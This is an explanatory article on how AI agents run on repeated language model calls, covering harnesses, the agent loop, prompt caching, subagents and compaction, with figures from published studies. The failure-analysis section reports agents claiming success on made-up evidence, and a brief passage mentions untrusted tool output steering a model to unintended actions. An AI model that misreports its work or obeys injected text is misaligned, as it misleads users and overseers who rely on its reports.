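# How AI agents are built from language model calls, and why their behaviour is hard to inspect

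## From a single model call to an agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a language model repeatedly, where the model's output determines what the program does next. A language model is a statistical model of text that produces a continuation of a given passage. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that searches the web, runs a command or edits a file when the model's output contains an instruction to do so. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, and the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude increasingly do too.

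Everything an agent does rests on the model call, a single request in which a text goes in and a text comes out.

### Tokens, sampling and the context window

Before a model can process a text, software must turn it into numbers. The software cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, single characters, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its position in a fixed vocabulary. In the programmer Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*, the phrase "the cat sat on the", with a space at the end, becomes the six integers 3086, 9059, 10139, 402, 290 and 220. A model with a different vocabulary would use different numbers. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space in front of it can be three different tokens.

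From the sequence of tokens the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, a measure of how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary and T, the temperature, sets how evenly the probability spreads. Near zero, almost all of it falls on the top-scoring token; a higher T gives the others more of a chance. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model on the lengthened sequence. This drawing is what engineers mean by sampling. The tokens arrive one at a time, which is why many applications can show an answer as it forms, as the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

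Two identical calls can return different answers because of the random draw. Developers have long been able to suppress most of this variation by lowering T, or to request the probabilities of the tokens that were not drawn. These options are now largely unavailable for OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove both settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons first.

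Most current models reason by writing a passage that works through the problem before they write the answer. They generate this passage token by token, like all their other text. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, Claude Opus 5.5 is asked to pick the Latin for "ant" from three options. It returns only the letter C, but the call uses 32 output tokens, which include reasoning text that the response does not show.

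Each model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can handle. The standard version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations in 2023, had a window of about 4,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a version with 16,000, enough for some 20 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 1,050,000 tokens, or very roughly 790,000 English words, of which the output may take up 128,000. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

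The user's message often takes up only a small part of the context window. Standing instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool descriptions, tool results and reasoning text also count towards the limit. The model doesn't use everything that fits equally well. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which engineers call context rot.

### Why a chat needs its whole history

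A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, because using it does not change the numbers that training fixed inside it. A chat still seems continuous because the software around the model stores the conversation and sends all of it again with every new message, marking which parts came from the user and which from the model. Someone who asks about Friday's trains and then types "and on Saturday?" gets a sensible reply because the second prompt (the whole text sent to the model in one call) includes the first question and its answer.

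Developers can send Claude a conversation history containing replies it never wrote, and Anthropic describes this as an ordinary way to use the service. Claude has no memory of its own to check those replies against. Reasoning text is better protected, because Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to it and the service rejects requests in which someone has altered it.

Resending the whole conversation with each call is wasteful. If each exchange in a chat adds 500 tokens, the twentieth call handles about 10,000 tokens, and the twenty calls together handle 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000. Bolin confirms that the data Codex sends also grows with the square of the conversation's length. Providers reduce the repeated work by caching, which reuses the computation for an opening stretch of text that has not changed since a recent call. Anthropic is also testing "message threads", which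 let a developer send only the new messages. Anthropic's server stores the conversation for a few minutes after the last request, but the model itself still retains nothing between calls.

### What the model does and what the harness does

A model that can only write text can look up a fare or delete a file only by writing a request that other software carries out. That software, called the harness, builds each prompt, runs the tools and decides when to call the model again. Weber (2026) describes the same division in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a survey of 22 such systems. The model produces a call with suitable parameters, while the surrounding system holds the passwords, network addresses and code needed to execute it.

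Willison gives a minimal example of the exchange, a question about the weather in San Francisco. The prompt begins with an instruction to look up the weather by writing the function name get_weather, followed by a city in brackets, between two marker tags. The model does this and stops. The harness finds the tags by simple pattern matching, runs the function, and builds a second prompt that contains everything so far plus the result, 61 degrees and partly cloudy. In a second call, the model turns this into a sentence for the user. The text between the tags is a tool call, and it differs from the model's other output only in that the harness looks for it.

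The harness can also reject a tool call. *Components of A Coding Agent*, by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, lists checks the harness can make before anything runs: whether the tool exists, the arguments are valid, the user has to approve the call, and a file is inside the permitted folder. Newer models still rely on the developer's application to run tools, although GPT-6 can continue reasoning while it waits for a slow one.

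How much of an agent's skill comes from the model and how much from the harness is debatable. Raschka suspects, though he calls it speculation, that one of the best freely downloadable models of early 2026 would have performed about as well as its commercial rivals in an equally good harness. If he is even partly right, an agent's good or bad results may have little to do with the model named on the product.

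Text from outside can also cause problems, because tool results enter the same prompt as the developer's instructions. In 2023, OpenAI pointed to a demonstration in which untrusted text returned by a tool led a model to take unintended actions.

### One request, three designs

People have used the word "agent" for many kinds of programs built on these parts. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, drew a distinction that many developers have since adopted. In a workflow, the calls and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Willison (2024), in a blog note of the same title about Anthropic's article, welcomed the clarity and complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. The complaint still applies. Weber, for example, uses the term for any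 component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. Anthropic's usage is more helpful for working out where a decision came from, because it distinguishes steps chosen by a programmer from steps determined by a model's output.

Take the request "find the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday".

A chatbot that replies with a single model call can use only the prompt and what the model learned in training, so it cannot look up a timetable. The model can write that early bookings tend to cost less, but any fare it names would be made up or come from old text. Unless the software has put today's date in the prompt, the model cannot work out which Friday the user means.

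A travel company that expects thousands of these requests might build a workflow with two model calls. The first call extracts the departure station, destination and date in a fixed format. Ordinary code then checks the date, queries a fares database and sorts the results by price. The second call receives the cheapest result and writes a polite sentence presenting it. Anthropic calls this kind of sequence prompt chaining. Its advantage is that every request follows the same steps, but that causes a problem here because the user didn't name a departure station. The workflow will stop or use a default unless the programmer anticipated the omission and wrote code to handle it.

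An agent gets the request and a list of tools, say a fare search and a web search, but no fixed sequence of steps. Suppose the prompt also includes a stored note that the user lives in Paris. On the first call, the model writes a tool call for fares from Paris to Lyon. The harness runs the search and appends the results, the cheapest of which is €39. On the second call, the model could write its answer, but it writes another search that allows a change of trains, and the harness returns a €25 ticket for a train at 6.12 in the morning. On the third call, the model writes the reply. No one set the number of calls in advance. On another day, the same request might end after one search, or with a question about where the user wants to leave from.

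Weber finds the same gradation in real products. A plain chat makes one call per request, a workflow makes a number of calls fixed by its process, and a coding agent has no set limit. Users can check less of the work as the number of calls grows. A chat user can judge each answer as it comes, but the user of a coding agent typically sees only the final result. Anthropic adds that agents cost more and their errors can compound, and advises developers to prefer the simplest design that meets their needs.

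### From ReAct to the ordinary chat window

The agent's cycle of calling the model, running a tool and calling the model again comes largely from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022). The paper's main experiments used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without retraining it. The prompt included a few handwritten examples in which a thought led to an action, the action to an observation, and the observation to the next thought. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model could take three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" found the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submitted the answer.

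In the paper's notation, the agent's set of possible actions expands from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action drawn from L is called a thought. It doesn't change the outside world and only adds to the text the model reads at the next step.

ReAct scored 60.9 per cent on Fever, a test of fact-checking, against 56.3 for written reasoning without actions and 58.9 for actions without reasoning. But it scored 27.4 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, slightly below the 29.4 for reasoning alone. The team then read 200 HotpotQA attempts by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56 per cent of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning accounted for 47 per cent of ReAct's failures, against 16 per cent for reasoning alone, and one frequent pattern was a loop in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions.

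Yao and colleagues also wrote that people could read the thoughts "to understand the decision basis of model actions". *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) gave reason to doubt this. Its experiments used tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores on which ReAct had done especially well. The gains came from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. The finding concerns models that imitated examples in a prompt, so it does not transfer directly to later models with special training. But it does mean that a sensible thought followed by a successful action is weak evidence that the thought produced the action.

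Developers soon began training models specifically to use tools. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to choose which tools to call, when, and with what arguments, starting from a handful of demonstrations for each tool. The tools included a calculator, a calendar and a search engine. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that it had trained to recognise when a request needed a function and to write the call in a strict format that software can read. Willison, in *OpenAI*, a note on the release, called this effectively an implementation of ReAct. By April 2025 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to teach its o3 and o4-mini models when to use tools (OpenAI, 2025).

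Those two models ran inside ChatGPT. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, and the model searches for utility data, writes a program to make a forecast, draws a graph and explains it. Neither model is still available in ChatGPT, but the method has spread. Weber finds a ReAct loop in the coding agents of four major providers, and OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Astra with browser control and business plug-ins in ChatGPT Work. The user still types a request and reads a reply, which may have taken one model call or, as Bolin says of coding agents, hundreds of tool calls.

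Suppose the reply recommends the 6.12 from Paris and misses a cheaper train. Every step passed through text: the developer's instructions, the note about the user's address, both searches, the lists of fares and any reasoning along the way. The harness could have saved all of it, yet it would still be hard to say what produced the answer.

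## The agent loop, step by step

Engineers call the agent's cycle of model calls and tool runs the agent loop. In outline it looks like this:

```
prompt = system prompt + tool descriptions + user's message
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    output = call_model(prompt)
    prompt = prompt + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    for each tool call in output:
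        if the rules permit it: result = run(tool call)
        else: result = "permission denied"
        prompt = prompt + result
stop with an error: limit reached
```

Nothing leaves the prompt in this version. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use a notation that makes the growth easy to follow. Let C(k) be the prompt, or context, of call k, G(k) the text the model generates in that call, and R(k) the result that comes back from the tool. Then

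C(k+1) = C(k) ⊕ G(k) ⊕ R(k),

where ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. A whole run is therefore a single long text: the first prompt, then an output, a result, an output, a result, and so on until an output that requests no tool.

### How much code the loop needs

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small coding agent that Valente built for teaching and research, and prints its full loop, which takes 18 lines of Python. The system prompt takes 33 lines. With gpt-5.4-mini as the model, Ark solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks on a toy online shop, and all ten runs together cost less than 50 US cents. Ten tasks, each tried once, are too few to judge Ark's ability well, but they show that the loop works. Valente also compares Ark with OpenAI's Codex and with OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, and classes all three as ordinary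 "while" loops in which the model picks the next tool.

The other 1,450 or so lines of Ark are supporting code. The largest file, at 346 lines, checks and repairs patches (lists of line-by-line changes to files), because the model sometimes wrote the right change but put the wrong line counts in the patch header.

This supporting code can greatly affect how well an agent performs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven models from 2025, each in three harnesses, on the same 89 command-line tasks in *Failure as a Process*. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 per cent in one harness and 40 per cent in another, while GPT-5 ranged from 34 to 45 per cent. These results fit Raschka's suspicion that the harness accounts for much of the difference between agents, although the choice of harness made little difference for some of the other models.

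### What each call receives

Bolin follows one request, "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", through Codex. A README is the file that introduces a software project.

Codex starts the run by sending OpenAI's server a set of standing instructions, a list of tools and five input items. The tools include a shell, through which the model can have any command run on the user's computer, and a tool for updating a written plan. The input items include a note on which folders Codex may write to, another giving the current folder and, last, the user's sentence. The server assembles all this into one prompt.

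The first call cannot produce a diagram of any use, because the prompt doesn't contain the README or any of the project's code. The model returns some reasoning, most of it in encrypted form, and a tool call. Without its less important fields, the tool call is:

```
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "cat README.md"},
 "call_id": "call_8675309"}
```

The command "cat" prints the contents of a file. Codex runs it on the user's machine and puts the output in a new item with the same call_id as the tool call. When the model makes several tool calls in one response, the call_id links each result to its call.

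The second call receives eight input items: the original five, unchanged and in the same order, then the reasoning, the tool call and the text of the README. The model can now use the file's contents. Bolin doesn't describe the later calls, in which the model would have to look at the code and write the diagram into the README. Each would add its tool calls and their results to the end of the list.

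The run ends when the model returns a plain message saying it has added a diagram explaining the client/server architecture. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, which starts a new run. The input to its first call contains every item from the last request, followed by the model's message and the user's reply. It therefore still includes the README as it was before the edit, many items back.

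The run produces a message on the screen and a changed file on the disk. The file is usually what the user wanted. The message is the model's description of the work. The model generates it like any other text, and the harness doesn't check it against the file.

### From a tool call to a result

The harness first has to find the tool call in the output. This is easy in Codex, because OpenAI's server returns tool calls as separate items with a type label. Ark uses the older ReAct layout, in which the model must write three labelled lines: a thought, an action and the input for that action. Valente found that models sometimes leave out the action or add an "Observation" line, which ReAct reserves for the tool's result. An invented observation left in the prompt would look just like a real one at the next call, so Ark's system prompt forbids the line and the harness checks for it. If the output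 breaks the format, Ark sends it back once for correction and stops with an error if the second attempt also fails.

The harness then checks whether the call is permitted. According to Anthropic, the developer can list tools that Claude Code runs without asking, such as those that only read files, and tools that it never runs. A rule can also cover a family of commands, such as everything that starts with "npm", the standard package manager for JavaScript. Depending on the mode, the harness asks the user about the rest. When someone refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another way or reports that it couldn't go on. A refusal changes the agent's path without ending the loop, so an odd detour in a run may be due to a call the user refused.

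Developers can also attach their own code, called hooks by Anthropic, at this point. A hook can block a tool call or change it before it runs. Anyone who wants to know what an agent did therefore has to check what the harness executed as well as what the model wrote.

Then the harness runs the tool. If one output contains several tool calls, Claude Code can run the read-only ones at the same time, but it runs those that change something one after another so that they don't interfere. Anthropic's example is a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model first requests a test run, which returns three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. Its last output is a sentence telling the user that the tests pass. The task takes four model calls, the third of which requests both the edit and the second test run.

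### When the loop stops

The loop normally ends when the model produces an output without a tool call. In Ark, the model must instead name a special action, "finish", and submit its patch. In both designs, the model's output ends the run, and the loop doesn't check whether the task is done. In both of Ark's failures, the model submitted an incomplete patch. In one, it renamed a function but left the old name in use elsewhere in the project. In the other, its patch handled only some of the invalid orders that the code was supposed to reject. Both patches passed the tests that the agent could run but failed the hidden ones.

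A run can also end when it reaches a limit. Claude Code lets developers cap the number of turns (passes through the loop) and the amount of money spent. With a cap of two turns, the auth.ts run would have stopped before the edit and returned an error instead of a closing message. The spending cap is less exact because the cost of a call is known only after the response arrives. A run can therefore exceed its budget by the cost of one response, plus whatever its subagents are still spending. A call can also end early because the output reaches its maximum length, the context window is full, or the model declines the request.

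An agent that has gone wrong often keeps going. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs and marked the point in each after which they saw no recovery. Only 18 per cent of the runs ended soon after that point. The others went on repairing the wrong thing, repeating themselves or running checks that could no longer help. In 26 per cent of the failed runs, the agent claimed success on made-up evidence, and this usually began at or after the point of no recovery. A confident message at the end of a long run therefore deserves a separate check.

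Sometimes the model didn't write the closing message. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A user would see an answer in the usual place and have no reason to suspect that an agent hadn't written it.

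### What a run costs

An agent's input grows in the same way as that of a long chat, but from a much larger first prompt. Suppose that prompt has P tokens and each step adds d tokens of output and tool results. Call k then receives P + (k − 1)d tokens, and N calls together receive

N·P + d·N(N − 1)/2.

Suppose an agent's first prompt has 12,000 tokens, mostly instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds 1,500. Over 20 calls, the first prompt is resent each time and accounts for 240,000 input tokens, while the added text accounts for 285,000, for a total of 525,000. The last prompt has only 40,500.

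| Model calls | Tokens in the last prompt | Input tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 25,500 | 187,500 |
| 20 | 40,500 | 525,000 |
| 40 | 70,500 | 1,650,000 |
| 200 | 310,500 | 32,250,000 |

Going from 20 calls to 200 multiplies the total by about 61. A coding agent may make 200 calls or more on a large task. The last prompt in a 200-call run would still fit easily into the million-token windows of current models, so cost can become a problem long before the window fills up.

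### Why appending is cheaper than editing

Prompt caching avoids most of this repeated computation. When a model processes a prompt, it computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token, called key-value states, and reuses them when it processes later tokens. A token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next prompt opens with exactly the same tokens, the provider can therefore load their saved states and compute only the new part. If even one token near the top changes, the provider must recompute the states for that token and everything after it.

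The loop fits this well, since each prompt opens with the whole of the previous one. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write tokens to the cache and, on most of its recent models, a tenth of the normal price to read them back. In the 20-call example, each token is new once and comes from the cache every time after that:

40,500 × 1.25 + 484,500 × 0.1 = 99,075.

If every call hits the cache, the run costs as much as 99,075 ordinary input tokens, less than a fifth of 525,000. On GPT-6.2 Astra, where cache reads cost a twentieth of the normal input price, the figure falls to 74,850. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists similar prices, with reads at a tenth of the input price for most Claude models, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1.

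Suppose that before the eleventh call, the harness corrects one word near the top of the 27,000-token prompt. Nearly all of the text no longer matches the cache, so the call costs the equivalent of about 33,750 tokens, more than seven times the 4,425 it would have cost without the edit.

This is why coding agents add to the history and avoid changing it. If the user switches to another folder halfway through a conversation, Codex leaves the old note about the current folder in place and appends a new one. The prompt then contains two conflicting notes, and the model has to go by the later one. An early version of Codex accidentally caused cache misses by listing some outside tools in an inconsistent order. With models from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI places the separate instructions field after the conversation instead of before it, so a developer who wants the cheaper rate has to put lasting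 instructions in the first message.

Claude's cache entries last five minutes by default, counted from the start of the request. If a response takes four minutes to write, about one minute is left for the tool to run and the next call to begin.

On Anthropic's newest models, a call can also fail if the harness has edited the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a check on the reasoning text that the harness sends back with the history. Reasoning that comes after an edit no longer matches its context, and the service may reject the request.

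An unedited history makes a run easy to inspect, because the last prompt begins with the full text of every earlier one. An investigator can cut it short to see what the model was given at any earlier call. This stops working once the harness shortens the history to save space, which most coding agents do when the context window fills up (compaction). Ark shortens it throughout the run, sending only the four most recent steps and a list of the files read and searches made so far. By the sixth call, the prompt no longer contains the contents of a file read at the first step, although the list still names the file. To know what the model was working from at a particular call, an investigator would need the prompt for that call.

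Appending also preserves mistakes. If the model misreads a file at step 3, both the file and the misreading stay in the prompt for the rest of the run, and any correction has to be added after them.

### How early steps shape later ones

The model's outputs, rather than the loop's code, determine the order of steps in a run. All ten of Ark's runs used the same 18 lines of code. In six of them, the agent listed the files, read some of them, submitted a patch, applied it and ran the tests. In the other four, it took extra steps to explore the project.

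Those outputs then become part of the model's input. If the model writes at step 3 that the bug is in the login code, that sentence is in the prompt at step 4, along with the file contents and test results. The prompt records that the model wrote the sentence, but not whether anyone has checked it.

Small differences can therefore grow. Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents based on three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They ran the agents ten times on each problem and collected 60,000 runs in two harnesses. Two runs of the same agent on the same problem typically diverged within the first one per cent of their text. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the top-scoring token, delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests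 they process at the same time, and this is sometimes enough to change which token scores highest.

One pair of runs, both at temperature zero, concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory and succeeded.

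One pair of runs can't show that the choice of words decided the outcome, because the model drew thousands of further tokens after the split, and any of them might have mattered more. The study does show how much the outcome varies overall. One of the agents solved 34.4 per cent of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5 per cent all five times. Results also vary between runs outside programming. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) put 739 questions to a company's question-answering agent ten times each, and traced most of the differences between runs to the step at which the agent planned what to look up.

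To find out which step mattered, one has to go back and run the agent again from there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with failed runs of an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download. They rebuilt the state of the computer as it was after step t, gave the agent its own history up to that point, let it continue many times with fresh random draws, and counted the successes. This estimates

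V(t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t.

For a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. The drop V(t − 1) − V(t) measures how much of that rate was lost at step t, and the drops across all steps add up to the starting rate. Measuring one run took 331 restarts on average.

In 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the success rate on restart came early, at a median of 28 per cent of the way through. In 35 of those runs, it came at or before the agent's first change to any file. The step usually looked harmless. About four in five of these steps were plain reading steps, which made up roughly the same share of all steps. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting library. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that step, but in none from just after it.

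The team also tried discarding the history. For 30 of the runs, they picked the point at which starting over looked better than continuing, and restarted the agent with an empty history and only the remaining steps. The new attempts succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 per cent for continuing.

These results have limits. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. The team also chose runs only from tasks that the agent solved in some attempts but not others, a minority of the 150 it tried. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. On those tasks, chance differences between attempts had no visible effect on whether the agent succeeded, though they may have changed the steps it took.

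Studies of larger collections of runs found similar timing, though they rely on a reader judging afterwards where each run went wrong. Zhao and colleagues placed the decisive error at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps, and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. The most common cause, in 30.7 per cent of the failures, was an assumption the agent had not checked. Wang and colleagues, who used Claude to read the runs, placed the typical fault 18 per cent of the way through.

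One of the runs in Zhao's collection shows how this happens. An agent based on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2 it issued a command to move into that folder. The command failed but printed nothing, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong place, with no error message for 16 steps in a row. At step 23 it tried to save the site to the project's version history and got an error that this was not a project folder. Someone who read only the end of the run would find a problem with the version history, but the cause was the command that had failed without an error message 21 steps earlier.

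Automated tools also have trouble finding errors made early in a run. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a program that looks for the step at which a coding agent went wrong. It found the right step 54 to 57 per cent of the time when the error was in the middle of the run, but only 19 to 26 per cent when it was in the first fifth. When the program chose the wrong step, it usually chose one after the actual error.

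An agent can recover from an early mistake. In Zhao's collection, 71 per cent of the successful runs contained at least one error, and the agent typically recovered within about five steps. Visible error messages appeared in 74 per cent of successful runs and 72 per cent of failed ones. Where they appeared, the agent responded to at least one in 92 per cent of the successful runs, but did so in time in only 37 per cent of the failed ones. Wang and colleagues found that 72 per cent of their failed runs contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the end, and that in most of these no agent acted on it.

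## How one call passes work to the next: fixed chains, subagents, summaries and memory

In the basic agent loop, each call receives everything that came before it, but many systems pass on less. A programmer may forward only the latest output, an agent may give part of its task to a second agent and get back a short report, and a harness may replace a long history with a summary. Notes an agent saves in one session can also appear in the prompts of another. Text missing from a prompt cannot directly influence that call, so anyone tracing the cause of an answer needs to know what each handover left out.

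### Fixed chains

Suppose a shop answers customers' emails with three model calls. The first call receives the email and the shop's refund policy, and drafts a reply in English. The second receives the draft and improves its tone, and the third translates the result into French. This is prompt chaining, as in the travel company's workflow for train fares.

The second call receives the whole draft, but not the email, the policy or any reasoning text behind the draft, unless the programmer adds them. If the draft promises refunds for 30 days and the policy allows 14, the French version will repeat the error, because the translating call has nothing to compare the number with. A person may also miss the error. Weber describes commercial workflow platforms on which staff can inspect intermediate results at set checkpoints, sometimes only when the software flags a case as critical or uncertain,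 so nobody looks at the other results.

Errors add up along a chain. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. For five steps that are each right 95 per cent of the time,

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step chain will be right about 60 per cent of the time, and a twenty-step chain about 36 per cent. For a five-step chain to be right 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

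Real chains depart from this sum, partly because programmers add checks. Suppose a check after each step catches 80 per cent of the errors, never rejects a correct output, and triggers one new attempt. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and the chain of five with probability 0.94. Later steps can also repair earlier ones. If the translating call also receives the customer's email, it may correct a misspelt name in the draft. Most of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied contained at least one error.

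Errors are rarely independent, either, because a confusing email may cause several calls to the same model to fail. If every step fails on the same 5 per cent of emails and none fails on the rest, the chain is right 95 per cent of the time. If no two steps fail on the same email, the chain is right only 75 per cent of the time. The figure of 77 per cent, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case.

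But checks are less useful when errors are correlated. If the checking call misreads the refund policy in the same way as the drafting call, it approves the draft. A new attempt may also repeat the mistake, and the 94 per cent figure depends on each new attempt being independent of the failed one.

### Subagents

A subagent is a second agent loop, with its own prompt and context window, that the main agent starts with a tool call. Anthropic explains that each of its subagents starts a fresh conversation. Tool calls and their results stay in that conversation, and only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent. Weber finds that the coding agents of four major providers all delegate work to subagents.

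Anthropic's *Explore the context window* illustrates this with a sample Claude Code session and representative token counts. The user types "Use a subagent to research session timeout handling, then fix it". The main agent gives the subagent a one-sentence task, "Research session timeout handling in this codebase." The subagent's prompt also contains a short system prompt, a copy of the project's instruction file, and its tools and skills. It does not contain the conversation so far or the main agent's saved notes. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report, which the main agent uses to write the fix.

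The main agent's prompt stays short because it never includes those files. The main agent also can't tell from that prompt whether the subagent overlooked a setting, only skimmed a file, or considered and rejected an explanation. The main agent could open the files itself, but then delegating would have saved little.

The task description can leave things out too. For example, if the user said ten messages earlier not to change the login code, the subagent receives that rule only through the project file or a task description into which the main agent has copied it.

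In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a larger version of the design, used in the Research feature of its Claude chatbot. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its prompt, because the system cuts the prompt short once it passes 200,000 tokens. It typically starts three to five subagents at once, which search the web and report back to it. The lead agent then writes an answer or starts more subagents. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

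On an internal research test, Anthropic paired a lead agent based on Claude Opus 4 with subagents based on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. This multi-agent system did 90.2 per cent better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing the job among subagents, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

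Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of the 90.2 per cent gain may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, not from dividing the work. A comparison with a single agent that used the same number of tokens would help to separate the two effects.

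Early versions of the system also depended heavily on how the lead agent described each task. It would write tasks as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic changed the instructions so that each task included an objective, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The lead agent could not redirect a subagent that was already running, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another, so a bad task description could not be corrected until the subagents reported back.

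At the time, Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit for teams of agents because they had fewer parts that agents could work on in parallel. But coding products now commonly use subagents, often for reading and searching. Anthropic recommends them for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, logs or files that nobody will need again.

Subagents and compaction are two ways to keep a long task within the context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the Kimi K2.5 model have compared the two. The paper proposes a further comparison, with both methods running in the same harness, to find out whether compaction is worth improving at all.

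### Replacing the history with a summary

Salle and colleagues write that most harnesses compact the history when it fills 90 to 95 per cent of the context window. *Compaction*, part of the manual for an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a default of 90 per cent. Compaction can also begin much earlier. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* gave a default of 150,000 tokens for compaction on its server, although several Claude models had context windows of a million tokens.

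The older method is to have the model write a summary. In early versions of Codex, the user typed "/compact", and Codex sent the model the whole conversation with an instruction to summarise it. The summary then replaced the conversation in later prompts, as Bolin describes. Later versions compact the conversation automatically. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that the vast majority of popular agents use summaries written by a model.

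A typical compaction removes 90 to 99 per cent of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and two runs on the same history may keep different information. The instruction to the model also affects what is kept. Anthropic's default instruction in May 2026 called for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but did not specifically mention rules that the user had set.

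A long run may go through many compactions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) provides a notation for this. Let P be the fixed part of the prompt, H(t) the history since the last compaction, R(t) the most recent exchange, which the harness keeps word for word, and M(t) the summary written at compaction t. Then

M(t) = S(M(t − 1), H(t)),

where S stands for the summarising call, and the next prompt is

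P ⊕ M(t) ⊕ R(t).

M(t) is the agent's only record of H(t), and the next summary builds on it. If M(1) leaves out a detail, M(2) can include it only if the agent has since come across it again, for example in a file.

Much therefore depends on what the harness puts in P. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the system prompt, the main project file and the agent's saved notes. Anthropic explains that it also re-reads up to five files that the agent had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the prompt includes only its location. Claude Code summarises rules that apply to one folder along with everything else, so they may be lost. The re-read files are the current versions, so if the agent has edited one since first reading it, the new prompt no longer contains the text the edit was based on.

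Developers can reduce some of these losses. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer version that lets developers keep recent turns word for word, replace the default instruction, and decide when to compact.

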